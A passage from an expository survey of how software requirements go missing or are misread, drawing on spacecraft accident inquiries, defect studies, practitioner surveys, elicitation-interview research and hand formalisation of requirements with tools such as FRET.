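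Engineers found seven variables at risk of conversion errors and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because the supplier wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and they judged that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin. The Board found no evidence that anybody had checked this judgment against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

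That decision also affected the tests. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that feeding a unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault, and that nobody did this mainly because the specification didn't contain the trajectory. The project ran many simulations of complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the two units. It had planned to include the real units' electronics and software, but changed the plan in 1992.

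Formal verification would probably have helped more here than with Mars Polar Lander. Proving that the conversion can't fail requires somebody to state a limit on the horizontal bias as a precondition. The proof wouldn't have shown that Ariane 5 would exceed that limit, but the limit would have been visible as a condition of using the software. The Board found that the real assumption was instead buried so deep in the documentation that outside reviewers could hardly have discovered it.

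### Comparisons across accidents

Two detailed cases can show how intent gets lost, but not how often. Nancy Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compared them with three other spacecraft accidents from 1998 and 1999:

- Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low, because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones.
- A Titan rocket left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered the wrong constant for a filter.
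- Controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months, after errors in changing the ground software and in carrying out routine manoeuvres.

Leveson found that in most of these accidents the components had worked as specified, and the disaster came from their combined behaviour. Her list of technical weaknesses includes poor or missing specifications, reuse of software without a new safety analysis, and unnecessary functions. Ariane's alignment function and the Milstar filter were both examples of the last. The manufacturer had found that the satellite didn't need the filter but left it in "for consistency".

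The Milstar constant and the orbiter's units also show that ordinary slips still destroy spacecraft. Nobody intended Milstar's filter to report zero roll, but on launch day the software showed a roll rate of zero when it should have registered the Earth's rotation, and nobody was assigned to check. A better statement of what stakeholders wanted would not have corrected the constant, although a required check of the roll rate before launch might have caught the error.

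Most of what the five accidents had in common was organisational: complacency, unclear responsibility and poor communication. On Mars Polar Lander, for example, the team had about half the money spent on the earlier Mars Pathfinder, many members worked 60 hours a week, and single individuals handled whole technical areas. But Leveson compared only accidents, and projects that had the same habits and succeeded would not have had an inquiry, so her comparison can't show how much those habits raise the risk. She also complained that several inquiries blamed the software without looking closely at how it was developed.

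The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, including fatal crushings, gas releases and a malfunctioning radiation shield. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade report, gives the primary causes as percentages. The counts below are those percentages of the 34 incidents, rounded to the nearest whole number.

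| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification was therefore the primary cause three times as often as design and implementation.

Some later papers give different figures for this study. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, attribute 40% of the incidents to requirements, 26% to hardware failures, 17% to use of the system, 11% to software bugs and 6% to maintenance. These figures can't come from HSE's classification, which sorted incidents by the project stage at which the cause arose and had no category for hardware failure. Also, no whole number of incidents out of 34 rounds to 40%. A change between editions doesn't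 explain the difference, because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the incident analysis from the 1995 edition. A second trade report, *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, agrees with FMLink, so 44% is the figure to use.

The figure still isn't an estimate for control systems in general. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases with obvious, preventable defects, and inadequate specifications make good teaching examples. Moving one incident to another category changes each category's share by three percentage points, and the incidents are at least three decades old.

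### Errors found in testing

Project defect records avoid some of this selection because engineers also keep them on projects that succeed. In 1993, Robyn Lutz of JPL published a study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, which explored the outer planets. Of these errors, 54% were safety-related (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo), meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

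For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the project had made the mistake likely. The blogger acolyer, in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, a summary of Lutz's paper, lists four types of safety-related fault:

- Behavioural faults, in which the software performs a required function incorrectly. These made up 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
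- Operating faults, in which the software omits a required operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults, which are nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit. When engineers found one, it was safety-related 73% of the time.
- Interface faults, in which the software interacts wrongly with another part of the system.

Functional faults, whether behavioural, operating or conditional, arose mainly because engineers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related cases of this kind, a requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Usually nobody had fully identified or understood the interface, and developers often lacked documents describing how the hardware behaved.

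This fairly describes what happened to Mars Polar Lander six years later. Lutz cited Leveson's 1991 list of common false assumptions about control systems, one of which is that engineers can realistically predict the software's environment, including momentary signals. Her recommendations included adding formal specifications to those in ordinary language, encouraging more informal conversation between teams, and requiring "defensive design", such as checks on incoming data and protection against overflow. Overflow protection would have prevented the conversion error on Ariane 5.

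Lutz's data also have a selection effect, because the errors came from integration and system testing. Programmers have usually tested their own modules by then and removed many simple coding mistakes, so the remaining errors tend to involve requirements and interfaces. Her data are good evidence of which errors get through early tests, but weaker evidence of how often people make each kind. The same caution applies to the finding by engineers writing for NASA (2013), who traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of requirements and of the design of functions or interfaces, "not coding errors".

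### Requirements discovered in flight

Engineers keep discovering requirements after testing ends. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, examined 463 reports from testing the two Mars Exploration Rovers and nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Testers and operators file these reports whenever a system does something they didn't expect, even if the software turns out to be correct. The reports are unusually useful for studying intent because they record both bugs and gaps between people's expectations and the written requirements.

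The flight counts below come partly from an earlier paper, Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, which gives the number of flight reports as 189.

| What engineers discovered and did | Testing (463 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|
| A new requirement, which they added to the software | 46 | 11 |
| A new requirement, which they handled with an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
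| A misunderstood requirement, which they documented better | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstood requirement, with no change | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the testing reports include minor problems. The share was 20% in the earlier paper, which covered the first 326 testing reports.

In the cases of misunderstanding, the software was correct. One tester assumed that a data channel gave the current value of a counter, but it gave the highest value so far. Another expected a switched-off component to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted, as its specification required. On one spacecraft, the word "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover. In 26 of the testing cases, the researchers thought that operators could make the same mistake in flight.

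The new requirements found in testing mostly concerned timing and start-up, where one component depended on another in a way nobody had noticed. Those found in flight were more unusual. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines the 44 critical flight problems that led engineers to change the onboard software. Fifteen changes only corrected code, nine corrected the design, and eleven added a new requirement. The other nine were unclassified or of other kinds.

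Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that left a spacecraft temporarily unable to determine its position. The other four compensated for hardware that had failed or didn't work as planned, including a damaged solar panel that wouldn't open properly. Engineers rarely had to correct a requirement that had been wrong from the start. Lutz and Mikulski inferred that testing had removed most such mistakes. They found it hard to see how better requirements work before launch could have prevented the rest, although they recommended more analysis of hazards and rare scenarios.

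Calling all eleven "missing requirements" makes elicitation sound worse than it was. When a solar panel jams, the people running the mission still want the same things, but a domain assumption has become false. Engineers write a new requirement because they can reprogram the spacecraft but can't repair its panel. An analyst could have asked "what if the panel jams?" before launch, but there are too many questions like that for a project to prepare for every possible answer.

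### Missing code in 55 incidents

The newest of these datasets comes from NASA. Lorraine Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, 90% of them in aerospace, including the 2023 loss of the Hakuto-R lunar lander (NASA, 2024). In 85% of the incidents the software produced wrong output, and in the rest it produced none. Prokop judged that 40% involved missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

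For missing code, the reviewers asked whether adding code could have averted the problem. They answered with hindsight, as Prokop acknowledges, which makes it much easier to think of the right line of code. They also asked a stricter question, whether people could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. For 16% of the incidents, they decided that people could not.

Missing code isn't the same as a missing requirement either. Mars Polar Lander counts as missing code, but the spacecraft's requirements did contain the relevant sentence. Prokop doubts that requirements in practice are ever detailed enough to prevent many of these errors. In 2007, F-22 fighters' software failed when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment. A requirement could have covered the date line, but she suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the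 problem.

The Ariane 5 entry is harder to understand. Prokop classifies the loss as a programming error and says that no code was missing, although protecting one more conversion would have kept both units running. NASA (2023), a bulletin about the same 55 incidents, attributes 18% to the software discipline itself, compared with 16% in Prokop's paper. That is ten incidents rather than nine, so one changed judgement is enough to explain the difference.

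### How classification changes the count

Johnson and Holloway quote Peter Ladkin, who called the Ariane 5 failure a requirements error and said such errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, a figure he attributed to a JPL study "that has become folklore". In Lutz and Mikulski's flight records, also from JPL, new requirements account for 11 of the 44 changes to flight software, fewer than code corrections do.

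Larger collections of defects disagree just as much. Johnson and Holloway compare two of them:

- Vinter classified more than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects with software embedded in equipment, and attributed 24% to requirements. Of these, 48% were misunderstandings, 27% concerned requirements that had changed, and 19% were missing constraints.
- Beizer classified more than 16,000 bug reports from projects funded by the US government, and attributed 8% to requirements.

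Johnson and Holloway attribute the threefold difference to the categories. Vinter had nine main categories and Beizer had several dozen, so fewer of Beizer's errors were classified under "requirements". A difference this large is unlikely to come from the US government writing better requirements than everyone else.

They also describe how hindsight can push an incident into that category. Any accident shows that the system did something people didn't want, and engineers would have prevented it if they had known, so it is easy to conclude that somebody must have missed a requirement. Their example is a Boeing 717 on which an engine shut down soon after take-off in 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, so that one could take over if the other failed. Some unused memory in one channel had changed from ones to zeros and failed a check, and solder joints in the other had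 cracked. With both channels failed, the controller cut power to the fuel valve, and a spring closed it.

An investigator could call this a requirements error, because the designers had wrongly assumed that the unused memory would keep its contents. But if the controller was already required to tolerate such changes, the mistake was in checking the design. An investigator who looked only at the software would also miss the cracked solder joints. Both channels used the same kind of resistor, which expanded and contracted differently from its circuit board, so both were vulnerable to the same cracks. Later that month the same aircraft lost power in its other engine, and that controller had cracked joints too.

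Even with better categories, these studies could not show what proportion of requirements went wrong, because none of them reports how many requirements the projects wrote. Forty-six missing requirements would be a much worse result for a project that wrote 500 than for one that wrote 50,000. The records also include only the omissions that somebody noticed. For example, the sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's software specification would not have appeared in any of them before December 1999.

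## Surveys of practitioners and studies of requirements interviews

Researchers also learn how requirements go missing by asking the people who write them. A survey can cover hundreds of projects that never had an inquiry or published their defect records.

### The "Naming the Pain" survey

In 2012, Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started a family of international surveys on requirements engineering, the work of finding out, writing down and managing requirements. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports on the second round, from 2014 and 2015. The researchers invited companies in Austria, Brazil, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Sweden and the United States, and one person answered for each company or independent business unit. Of the 354 organisations that agreed to take part, 228 finished the questionnaire,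 including 74 in Brazil and 41 in Germany.

The questionnaire had 35 questions. For the part on problems, respondents read a list of 21 that the researchers had compiled from earlier studies, and ranked the five most critical in their own experience. They then described causes and effects in their own words, and said which of the five they would call a major cause of project failure. The ten most common choices were:

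| Problem | Organisations that chose it | Of these, how many linked it to project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Underspecified requirements that allow various interpretations | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
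| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |
| Communication flaws within the team | 62 (27%) | 25 (40%) |
| Stakeholders who can't separate requirements from familiar solutions | 56 (25%) | 10 (18%) |
| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 (20%) | 24 (53%) |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 (34%) |
| Weak access to customer needs or business information | 42 (18%) | 16 (38%) |

Missing requirements therefore ranked first, and ambiguity tied for third. The listed problem closest to a false domain assumption, "weak knowledge of customer's application domain", was not in the top ten. None of the 21 problems concerned formal specifications, so the survey provides no evidence about translation errors.

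Missing requirements ranked among the top three problems for small, medium and large companies, whether they used agile methods (short cycles with frequent feedback) or planned most of the work in advance. They also came first in the survey's earlier round, which covered 58 German companies. But both rounds used the same list of problems, and the ranking depends on how that list groups them, much as the defect counts did. The list puts "incomplete" and "hidden" requirements in one entry but splits communication problems into two. If those two had shared an entry, between 93 and 155 organisations would have chosen it, which could have put it ahead of missing requirements.

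The respondents mostly build business software. Méndez Fernández and colleagues report that their data include fewer safety-critical systems than information systems, and that they can't reliably say how the ranking would change for safety-critical systems alone. When they coded the business areas, "finance" came up 26 times and "aerospace" five.

### The causes that respondents gave

Respondents gave 91 causes for incomplete or hidden requirements. About a third concerned the input to the work, much of which comes from the customer. Another third concerned methods, and 29% concerned people. The most common single causes were weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people handling the requirements, each with only about 9% of the answers, or roughly eight mentions. Time pressure accounted for about 5%, and poor elicitation techniques and missing completeness checks for about 4%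 each.

Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, looked more closely at the 14 Austrian and 74 Brazilian organisations. They asked about incomplete and hidden requirements separately. In each country, at least two thirds of those who answered agreed, fully or partly, that each problem applied to their own projects. For hidden requirements, 11 of 13 agreed in Austria and 46 of 67 in Brazil.

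Kalinowski and colleagues also write that most respondents in both countries ranked the problem as the most critical one, but their figures are 5 of 14 and 12 of 74. It was the most common first choice in each country, but it fell short of a majority in both, and far short in Brazil.

The Austrian respondents named seven causes, each once. The Brazilian respondents gave 35 answers, which the researchers sorted into 18 causes. The main ones were missing qualifications, lack of experience, missing domain knowledge, unclear business needs and poorly defined requirements. These results resemble the international ones partly because these 88 organisations make up more than a third of the international sample.

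*Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (Mafra, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2016) lists 13 causes of missing requirements that large agile organisations gave. Only one of them, unclear roles and responsibilities on the customer's side, came up twice, so the order of the causes doesn't mean much.

The answers also come from practitioners rather than their customers. In Brazil, 32 of the 71 people who stated their role were project managers and two were requirements engineers. Twenty organisations in the international sample blamed some problem on a customer who "does not know what he wants", but the customer might have blamed an analyst who never asked.

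The 2018 round had 488 participants, including 208 from Europe and 185 from South America. Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020), in *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, wanted to merge it with the 2014 data but couldn't, because the questionnaire had changed and different coders had sorted the free-text answers. They used the 2018 data to train Bayesian networks, statistical models in which knowing one fact changes the probability of others. Given the causes and effects that a respondent had reported, the best model listed five likely problems, and about 71% of the listed problems were ones the respondent had chosen. Practitioners' answers therefore follow patterns, but the models' accuracy is no evidence that the causes people named were the real ones, because the best models did not use the survey's assumption that causes lead to problems and problems lead to effects.

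### Why requirements stay hidden

Some requirements stay hidden because of tacit knowledge, which Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) define in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* as knowledge that a customer has but doesn't pass to the analyst for any reason. Practical skills, for example, are hard to put into words, and people don't mention what seems obvious. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that ordinary conversation depends on leaving the obvious unsaid, because spelling everything out would be tedious. This causes confusion only when the listener doesn't share the understanding that the speaker takes for granted.

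An art historian in Ferrari and colleagues' study wanted software that would use pictures from photo libraries to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the libraries stored the pictures as .jpg or .tiff files. The historian asked if that was important, then explained that there was no digital archive and that many of the pictures he cared about existed only on paper. He hadn't mentioned this earlier because it hadn't struck him as relevant to the software.

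Sometimes neither the customer nor the analyst knows about a requirement. In an interview about a smart lift, they discussed its functions and safety, but neither raised certification because neither knew about it. The analyst could not have discovered the requirement by questioning that customer, and needed to consult someone else or read the regulations.

Analysts may never consult the person who knows a requirement. Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, give the example of a system for buying and reselling loans. A bank lender needed it to handle both fixed-rate and adjustable-rate loans but had no part in the requirements work, so the document covered only fixed-rate loans. Even when analysts hear from everyone, they may find that people want incompatible things. Walia and Carver's sources describe projects that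 had no way to bring users and developers together to settle such conflicts. They also describe requirements that were wrong even though all parties had agreed to them.

Researchers have measured some of these reasons much better than others. For tacit knowledge, they have counts from interviews, which depend on their own judgement. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, found that tacit knowledge was a challenge, and noted that none of the earlier empirical studies it used for comparison had identified it. That could mean the problem is rare, but practitioners also can't easily report knowledge that nobody gave them.

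The evidence on stakeholders who were never asked is weaker. The closest entry in "Naming the Pain" is weak access to customer needs, which 42 organisations chose, but a team that doesn't know a stakeholder exists won't notice that it lacks access to her. The closest entry for conflicts between stakeholders is inconsistent requirements, which 44 organisations chose. This is an imperfect measure of conflict, because requirements can be inconsistent when nobody disagrees, and a disagreement won't show up in the document if one side's wishes were never written down. Mafra and colleagues list conflicting viewpoints only once among the causes they give for large agile organisations.

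### Ambiguity in interviews

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi held 34 interviews with 18 customers to see how misunderstandings arise. The customers brought ideas for software they would like to have. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine and mechanical engineering, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview. From his notes and the recordings, the researchers collected 232 statements that he had found ambiguous, about seven per interview.

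They use "ambiguity" more broadly than people do for written requirements. A statement is ambiguous if the analyst gives it a different meaning from the one the customer intended, or can't give it any meaning. Their framework breaks understanding into two conditions:

```
accessible  =  interpretable and acceptable

interpretable:  the analyst can give the words the intended meaning
acceptable:     that meaning fits the system's goals, the requirements so far,
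                the analyst's picture of the domain, and his idea of the design
```

An ambiguity occurs if the intended meaning isn't accessible, or if the analyst can also read the words in some other way. The main types looked like this in the interviews:

| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| The analyst can't interpret the words | The art historian mentions the "connoisseurship method", which means attributing a painting by comparing it with an artist's earlier work |
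| The analyst can interpret the words but can't see how they fit | A man who wants to know when his bus will arrive also wants to know where it is. He is thinking of switching to other transport if traffic is holding it up |
| Two readings both seem plausible | A dashboard should show what is going on in "specific areas", which could be places or topics |
| The analyst picks a wrong reading and notices | Players of a fitness game can "create" a character. The analyst thinks they select one at the start, but the character develops according to how they train |
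| The analyst picks a wrong reading and doesn't notice | A mother wants a baby swing whose movement can change. She means its direction, and the analyst assumes she means how fast it swings |

With the domain experts, 30% of the ambiguities came from words the analyst couldn't interpret and 21% from conflicts with his understanding of the domain. With the software engineers, 24% came from words he couldn't interpret and another 24% from double readings. Misreadings that the analyst didn't notice at the time made up 7% of the ambiguities with domain experts and 1% with software engineers.

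Those last figures are minimums because the study could count only misunderstandings that came to light. The one about the swing did so only because the mother later described a sequence with three movements in one direction and two in another. If she hadn't, the analyst would have written down the wrong requirement and the study would have missed the misunderstanding.

When the analyst asked about an ambiguity, the answer nearly always revealed something new. The researchers judged that only 9% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 4% of those with domain experts revealed nothing. With domain experts, 61% revealed tacit knowledge about the domain, and with software engineers, 59% revealed a tacit requirement.

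One customer, for example, wanted an app that tells people which bin to use, and mentioned fines for recycling incorrectly. The analyst had never heard of such fines. In the customer's town, the bins were inside apartment complexes and residents could be fined. The analyst learned from the remark about fines that his domain assumption was false for this customer.

An interview can also change what the customer wants. A physician asked for software to help general practitioners diagnose skin symptoms, so that they would refer fewer patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. Later he complained that these doctors often prescribed the wrong drug. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the main objective was to help doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. Software that only reduced referrals would have met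 his original request but might have worked against this objective.

Ferrari and colleagues warn against generalizing from their percentages. They developed the categories while sorting the statements, and they held most of the interviews with domain experts after drafting a first version of the theory, when the analyst was more alert to misunderstandings. The percentages also depend on what one analyst noticed. In *Interview Review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2017), other people reviewed interviews afterwards and found ambiguities that the analysts had missed in 46% of cases. That result was preliminary, but a follow-up by Ferrari and Gnesi (2018) also found a considerable number of undetected ambiguities.

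### Mistakes that interviewers make

Other studies look at the interviewer's technique. *Common mistakes of student analysts in requirements elicitation interviews* (Spoletini, 2017) lists nine main communication mistakes that experts identified from 18 recorded interviews involving 36 students. For *Learning from Mistakes* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2018), one researcher took notes while novices interviewed a customer, and two more went through the recordings. Together they identified 34 different mistakes under seven themes.

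*Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2019), a second study by Bano and colleagues, found that students had most trouble with wording their questions, leaving questions out, and putting the interview in a sensible order. Leaving out a question is the most direct way to miss a requirement, because the customer may have known the answer. The students didn't improve over three interviews. However, *Learning requirements elicitation interviews with role-playing, self-assessment and peer-review* (Ferrari, 2019) found that a course combining those three methods significantly reduced students' mistakes.

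Most participants in this research are students, who are convenient to study. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024), a family of experiments on how well analysts elicit information, drew most of its participants from a master's course in Madrid, although one experiment used 21 researchers and practitioners. Experienced analysts presumably forget fewer questions, but 41 of the 228 organisations in "Naming the Pain" cited lack of experience as a cause of their problems, so beginners' mistakes seem to matter outside the classroom too. The catalogues can't show how often working analysts make each mistake, or what share of the mistakes somebody corrects before the software is finished.

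### Human errors behind faulty requirements

Interviews are only one place where people go wrong. Walia and Carver reviewed 149 papers, 108 from software engineering and 41 from psychology, to classify the mistakes behind faulty requirements. They distinguish an error, which is a flaw in somebody's thinking, from a fault, which is what the error leaves in the document. They sort errors into 14 classes under three headings:

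- People errors cover poor communication, missing participants, ignorance of the domain or of the particular application, mistakes in carrying out a process, and other limits of human attention and memory. In their example of an ambulance dispatch system, an author who misunderstands the order of events has the system mark an ambulance as busy only after sending it out, so for a moment the system could send it to two emergencies.
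- Process errors cover unsuitable methods, bad management, weak elicitation, flawed analysis, and failure to keep track of which need each requirement serves.
- Documentation errors cover poor organisation, the lack of a standard format, and slips in writing. An author may understand perfectly well that large loans need different treatment and still write down the same rules for large and ordinary ones.

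Walia and Carver illustrate 13 of the 14 classes with an error and the fault it causes, and in six of these examples the fault is an omission. The causes include a customer who forgot to mention something, a lender nobody invited, weak elicitation, an analysis that overlooked a case, a badly organised document, and the lack of a standard template. Better interviewing would help with some of these omissions, but it can't reveal the needs of someone who isn't interviewed. It also wouldn't have prevented the omission from Mars Polar Lander's software specification, because the engineers already had the missing sentence in writing.

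The classification doesn't show how common each error is, but it does seem to help people find faults. Walia and Carver ran three experiments at Mississippi State University in which students inspected a requirements document, identified the errors behind the faults they found, and then inspected it again. In the second experiment, students who used the classification found significantly more faults on the second pass than a control group that inspected the document twice without it. But in the first experiment, and in the third, which repeated its design, the students inspected requirements they had written themselves. They could remember what they had been thinking, whereas an outside reviewer has to infer it from the document.

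## Engineers formalising requirements by hand

The students in Walia and Carver's experiments found more faults when they had a reason to reread a requirements document. Translating requirements into logic also requires a careful rereading, because engineers can't write a formula for a phrase they don't understand. Engineers have done this translation by hand for decades, and their results are the baseline for language models that attempt it.

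### "Proving the Shalls"

Engineers usually write avionics requirements as English sentences containing the word "shall". In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues tested whether formal methods could check such sentences early in a project at a reasonable cost. Their example was the mode logic of a flight guidance system, the part that determines which modes, such as following a selected heading, are guiding the aircraft. The system has two identical sides, and usually only one is active. The example was typical in size and complexity, but it wasn't a product in service.

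The team first collected the requirements in English. They then wrote an executable model of the system's behaviour, which had 41 inputs and was about 160 pages long. They translated 281 requirements into temporal logic by hand and used a model checker to compare the formulas with the model. A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach and, if a formula is false, produces a sequence of steps that breaks it.

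One requirement was that if Heading Select mode is off, pressing the heading switch shall turn it on. The paper gives the original and corrected versions in English. In the format that the team used for similar requirements, with simplified names, they come out roughly like this:

```
Original:   AG( not heading_selected →
                AX( switch_pressed → heading_selected ) )

Corrected:  AG( not heading_selected →
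                AX( (switch_pressed and side_active and no_higher_event)
                    → heading_selected ) )
```

AG means "in every state the system can reach" and AX means "in every possible next state". The model checker found two cases that violate the original. If the pilot presses the switch while this side of the system is inactive, this side ignores the press. If an event with higher priority arrives at the same moment, the system handles that event and drops the press.

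Miller and colleagues thought mentioning the active side added little, because engineers already understood it. The other counterexample belonged to a class of errors that simulation had missed. Twenty-one relevant inputs could change in the same step, and some combinations drove the model into an unsafe state. The team fixed this by ranking the events and letting only the highest-ranked one take effect.

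For the heading switch, the team changed the requirement to fit the model. The counterexample showed that the two disagreed, but not which one matched what pilots want. The same question arises with the flight director switch, which turns guidance cues on and off. The team tried to prove that pressing it always has an effect, but the proof failed because, in the model, the switch does nothing if the aircraft is flying too fast and the cues are on. When they added this exception to the theorem, the proof succeeded in under ten seconds, but somebody still had to ask pilots whether the exception was a good idea.

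Writing the model took several weeks, while translating a typical requirement took a few minutes and checking all 281 took less than an hour. Much of the clarification happened before the checker ran, because the team kept returning to the English requirements as they wrote the model. Some statements were "just wrong", and more needed reorganising. The paper reports "numerous errors" but no total, so there is no error rate to compare with a language model's.

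### NASA's lightweight studies

In the 1990s, a NASA team tried a less laborious approach, formalising only the most worrying parts of a document while it was still being written. *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, by Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, describes three such studies of fault protection, the software that detects and responds to spacecraft failures.

Two studies concerned the International Space Station. One covered 18 pages of general requirements, took about two person-months and raised 15 issues, three of them major. The other covered 15 pages on the station's main communications bus, took about one and a half person-months and found four major problems and some minor ones.

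| Major problem | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Some procedures had no requirement to report their status | Analysing the original flowchart |
| The order of the processing steps was unclear | Attempting a proof |
| Nothing required the software to check parameters against each other | Writing the formulas |
| Long sentences mixing "and" and "or" had several readings | Rewriting the sentences as truth tables |
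| Nothing required a check of the flag that forbids switching buses | An automatic check for overlapping conditions |
| Conditions that set the order of recovery actions were missing | The same automatic check |
| Some timing tests could never succeed | A model checker |

To confirm the ambiguity, the researchers asked four people to each turn the same bus requirement into a table. The four tables had different meanings. One difficulty was the phrase "in two consecutive processing frames", which could describe when the errors occur or when a terminal's fault handling is switched on.

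The timing problem arose in several tests that checked whether the software had tried a recovery action in the previous processing frame. After each action, the software waits for it to take effect, and it acts again only after errors in two consecutive frames. By then, the earlier action is more than one frame back, so the tests miss it.

The third study covered 85 pages of requirements for Cassini, a probe to Saturn. It took about twelve person-months, largely because the team had to learn to use a proof assistant, and it raised 37 issues:

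- 11 undocumented assumptions
- 10 cases where the requirements didn't deal properly with unusual or borderline situations
- 9 inconsistencies, or gaps in tracing one level of requirements to another
- 6 imprecise terms
- 1 logical error, in which higher-priority requests could keep a request waiting forever

All 11 assumptions were correct, so none was a defect yet. They were still worth recording because an assumption can become false when the system changes. Ariane 5's software, for example, relied on an assumption that had been true of the previous rocket but was not true of Ariane 5.

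### FRET's restricted English

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes how NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write formal requirements in something close to English. A sentence has up to seven fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. FRET has a ready-made formula for each of 560 combinations of scope, condition, probability and timing, and inserts the engineer's own terms into it. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET uses "eventually", which sets no deadline.

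Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of their requirements looks like this, with shorter names in the formula:

```
English:  The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and
          immediately stop robot motion
FRET:     Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately
          satisfy motion_stopped
Logic:    (lost → stopped) and
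          always( (not lost and next lost) → next stopped )
```

"Upon" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true, so the formula requires the robot to be still only at the moment it loses track of the user. Taken alone, it allows the robot to move again one step later, while it still can't tell where the user is. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would keep the robot still until tracking returned. Another requirement may prevent this problem, but the example shows that giving a word a fixed meaning helps only readers who know that meaning.

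Experts get formulas wrong too. While extending FRET, Mavridou and colleagues used an operator called "optional" where they needed one called "weak". For requirements that apply only in a certain mode, the resulting formula imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. They caught the mistake by automatically testing the formulas against randomly generated models, and warn that it would have been easy to miss by eye.

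The extended language could express 334 of the 391 probabilistic requirements collected from publications and an industrial partner. The partner supplied 21 of these, for an aircraft's perception system, and confirming that the formal versions matched their intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion. In one of them, the probability of detecting a runway intrusion must be above "0.99%" in the English but above 0.9999 in the formal version. The English is probably a slip for 99.99%, and a literal translation would have let the detector miss 99 intrusions in 100.

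### Requirements that come from hazards

Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 English requirements, which three of them had earlier helped derive from a hazard analysis. The analysts had looked for mistakes a person might make at each stage of dressing. They had also asked what would happen if the robot left out an action, took one when it shouldn't, acted too early or too late, or got a value wrong.

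One hazard was that the user might get in the robot's way, so the robot was required to pause and remind the user to keep still, warn a user who moves out of range, and make an emergency stop if there is a risk of collision. Someone who asks for a robot that can put a jacket on them is unlikely to mention any of this, so translating their request wouldn't produce these requirements.

A hazard analysis can also be incomplete. The analysis for the dressing robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) used simplified scenarios, so the developers refined the requirements by studying people dressing other people.

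Two researchers wrote the formal versions, and an expert on dressing robots and an expert on FRET checked every one. The 146 requirements became 117 distinct formal ones, because some split into several and others turned out to require the same behaviour. The formal versions replaced vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one place and five time steps in another, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can force engineers to choose a number, but they have to decide which number is right. The dressing expert based these numbers on laboratory experience, and the paper doesn't describe consulting people who need help getting dressed. Still, the numbers make the requirements much easier to challenge, because readers can see that the robot may miss one possible collision in ten.

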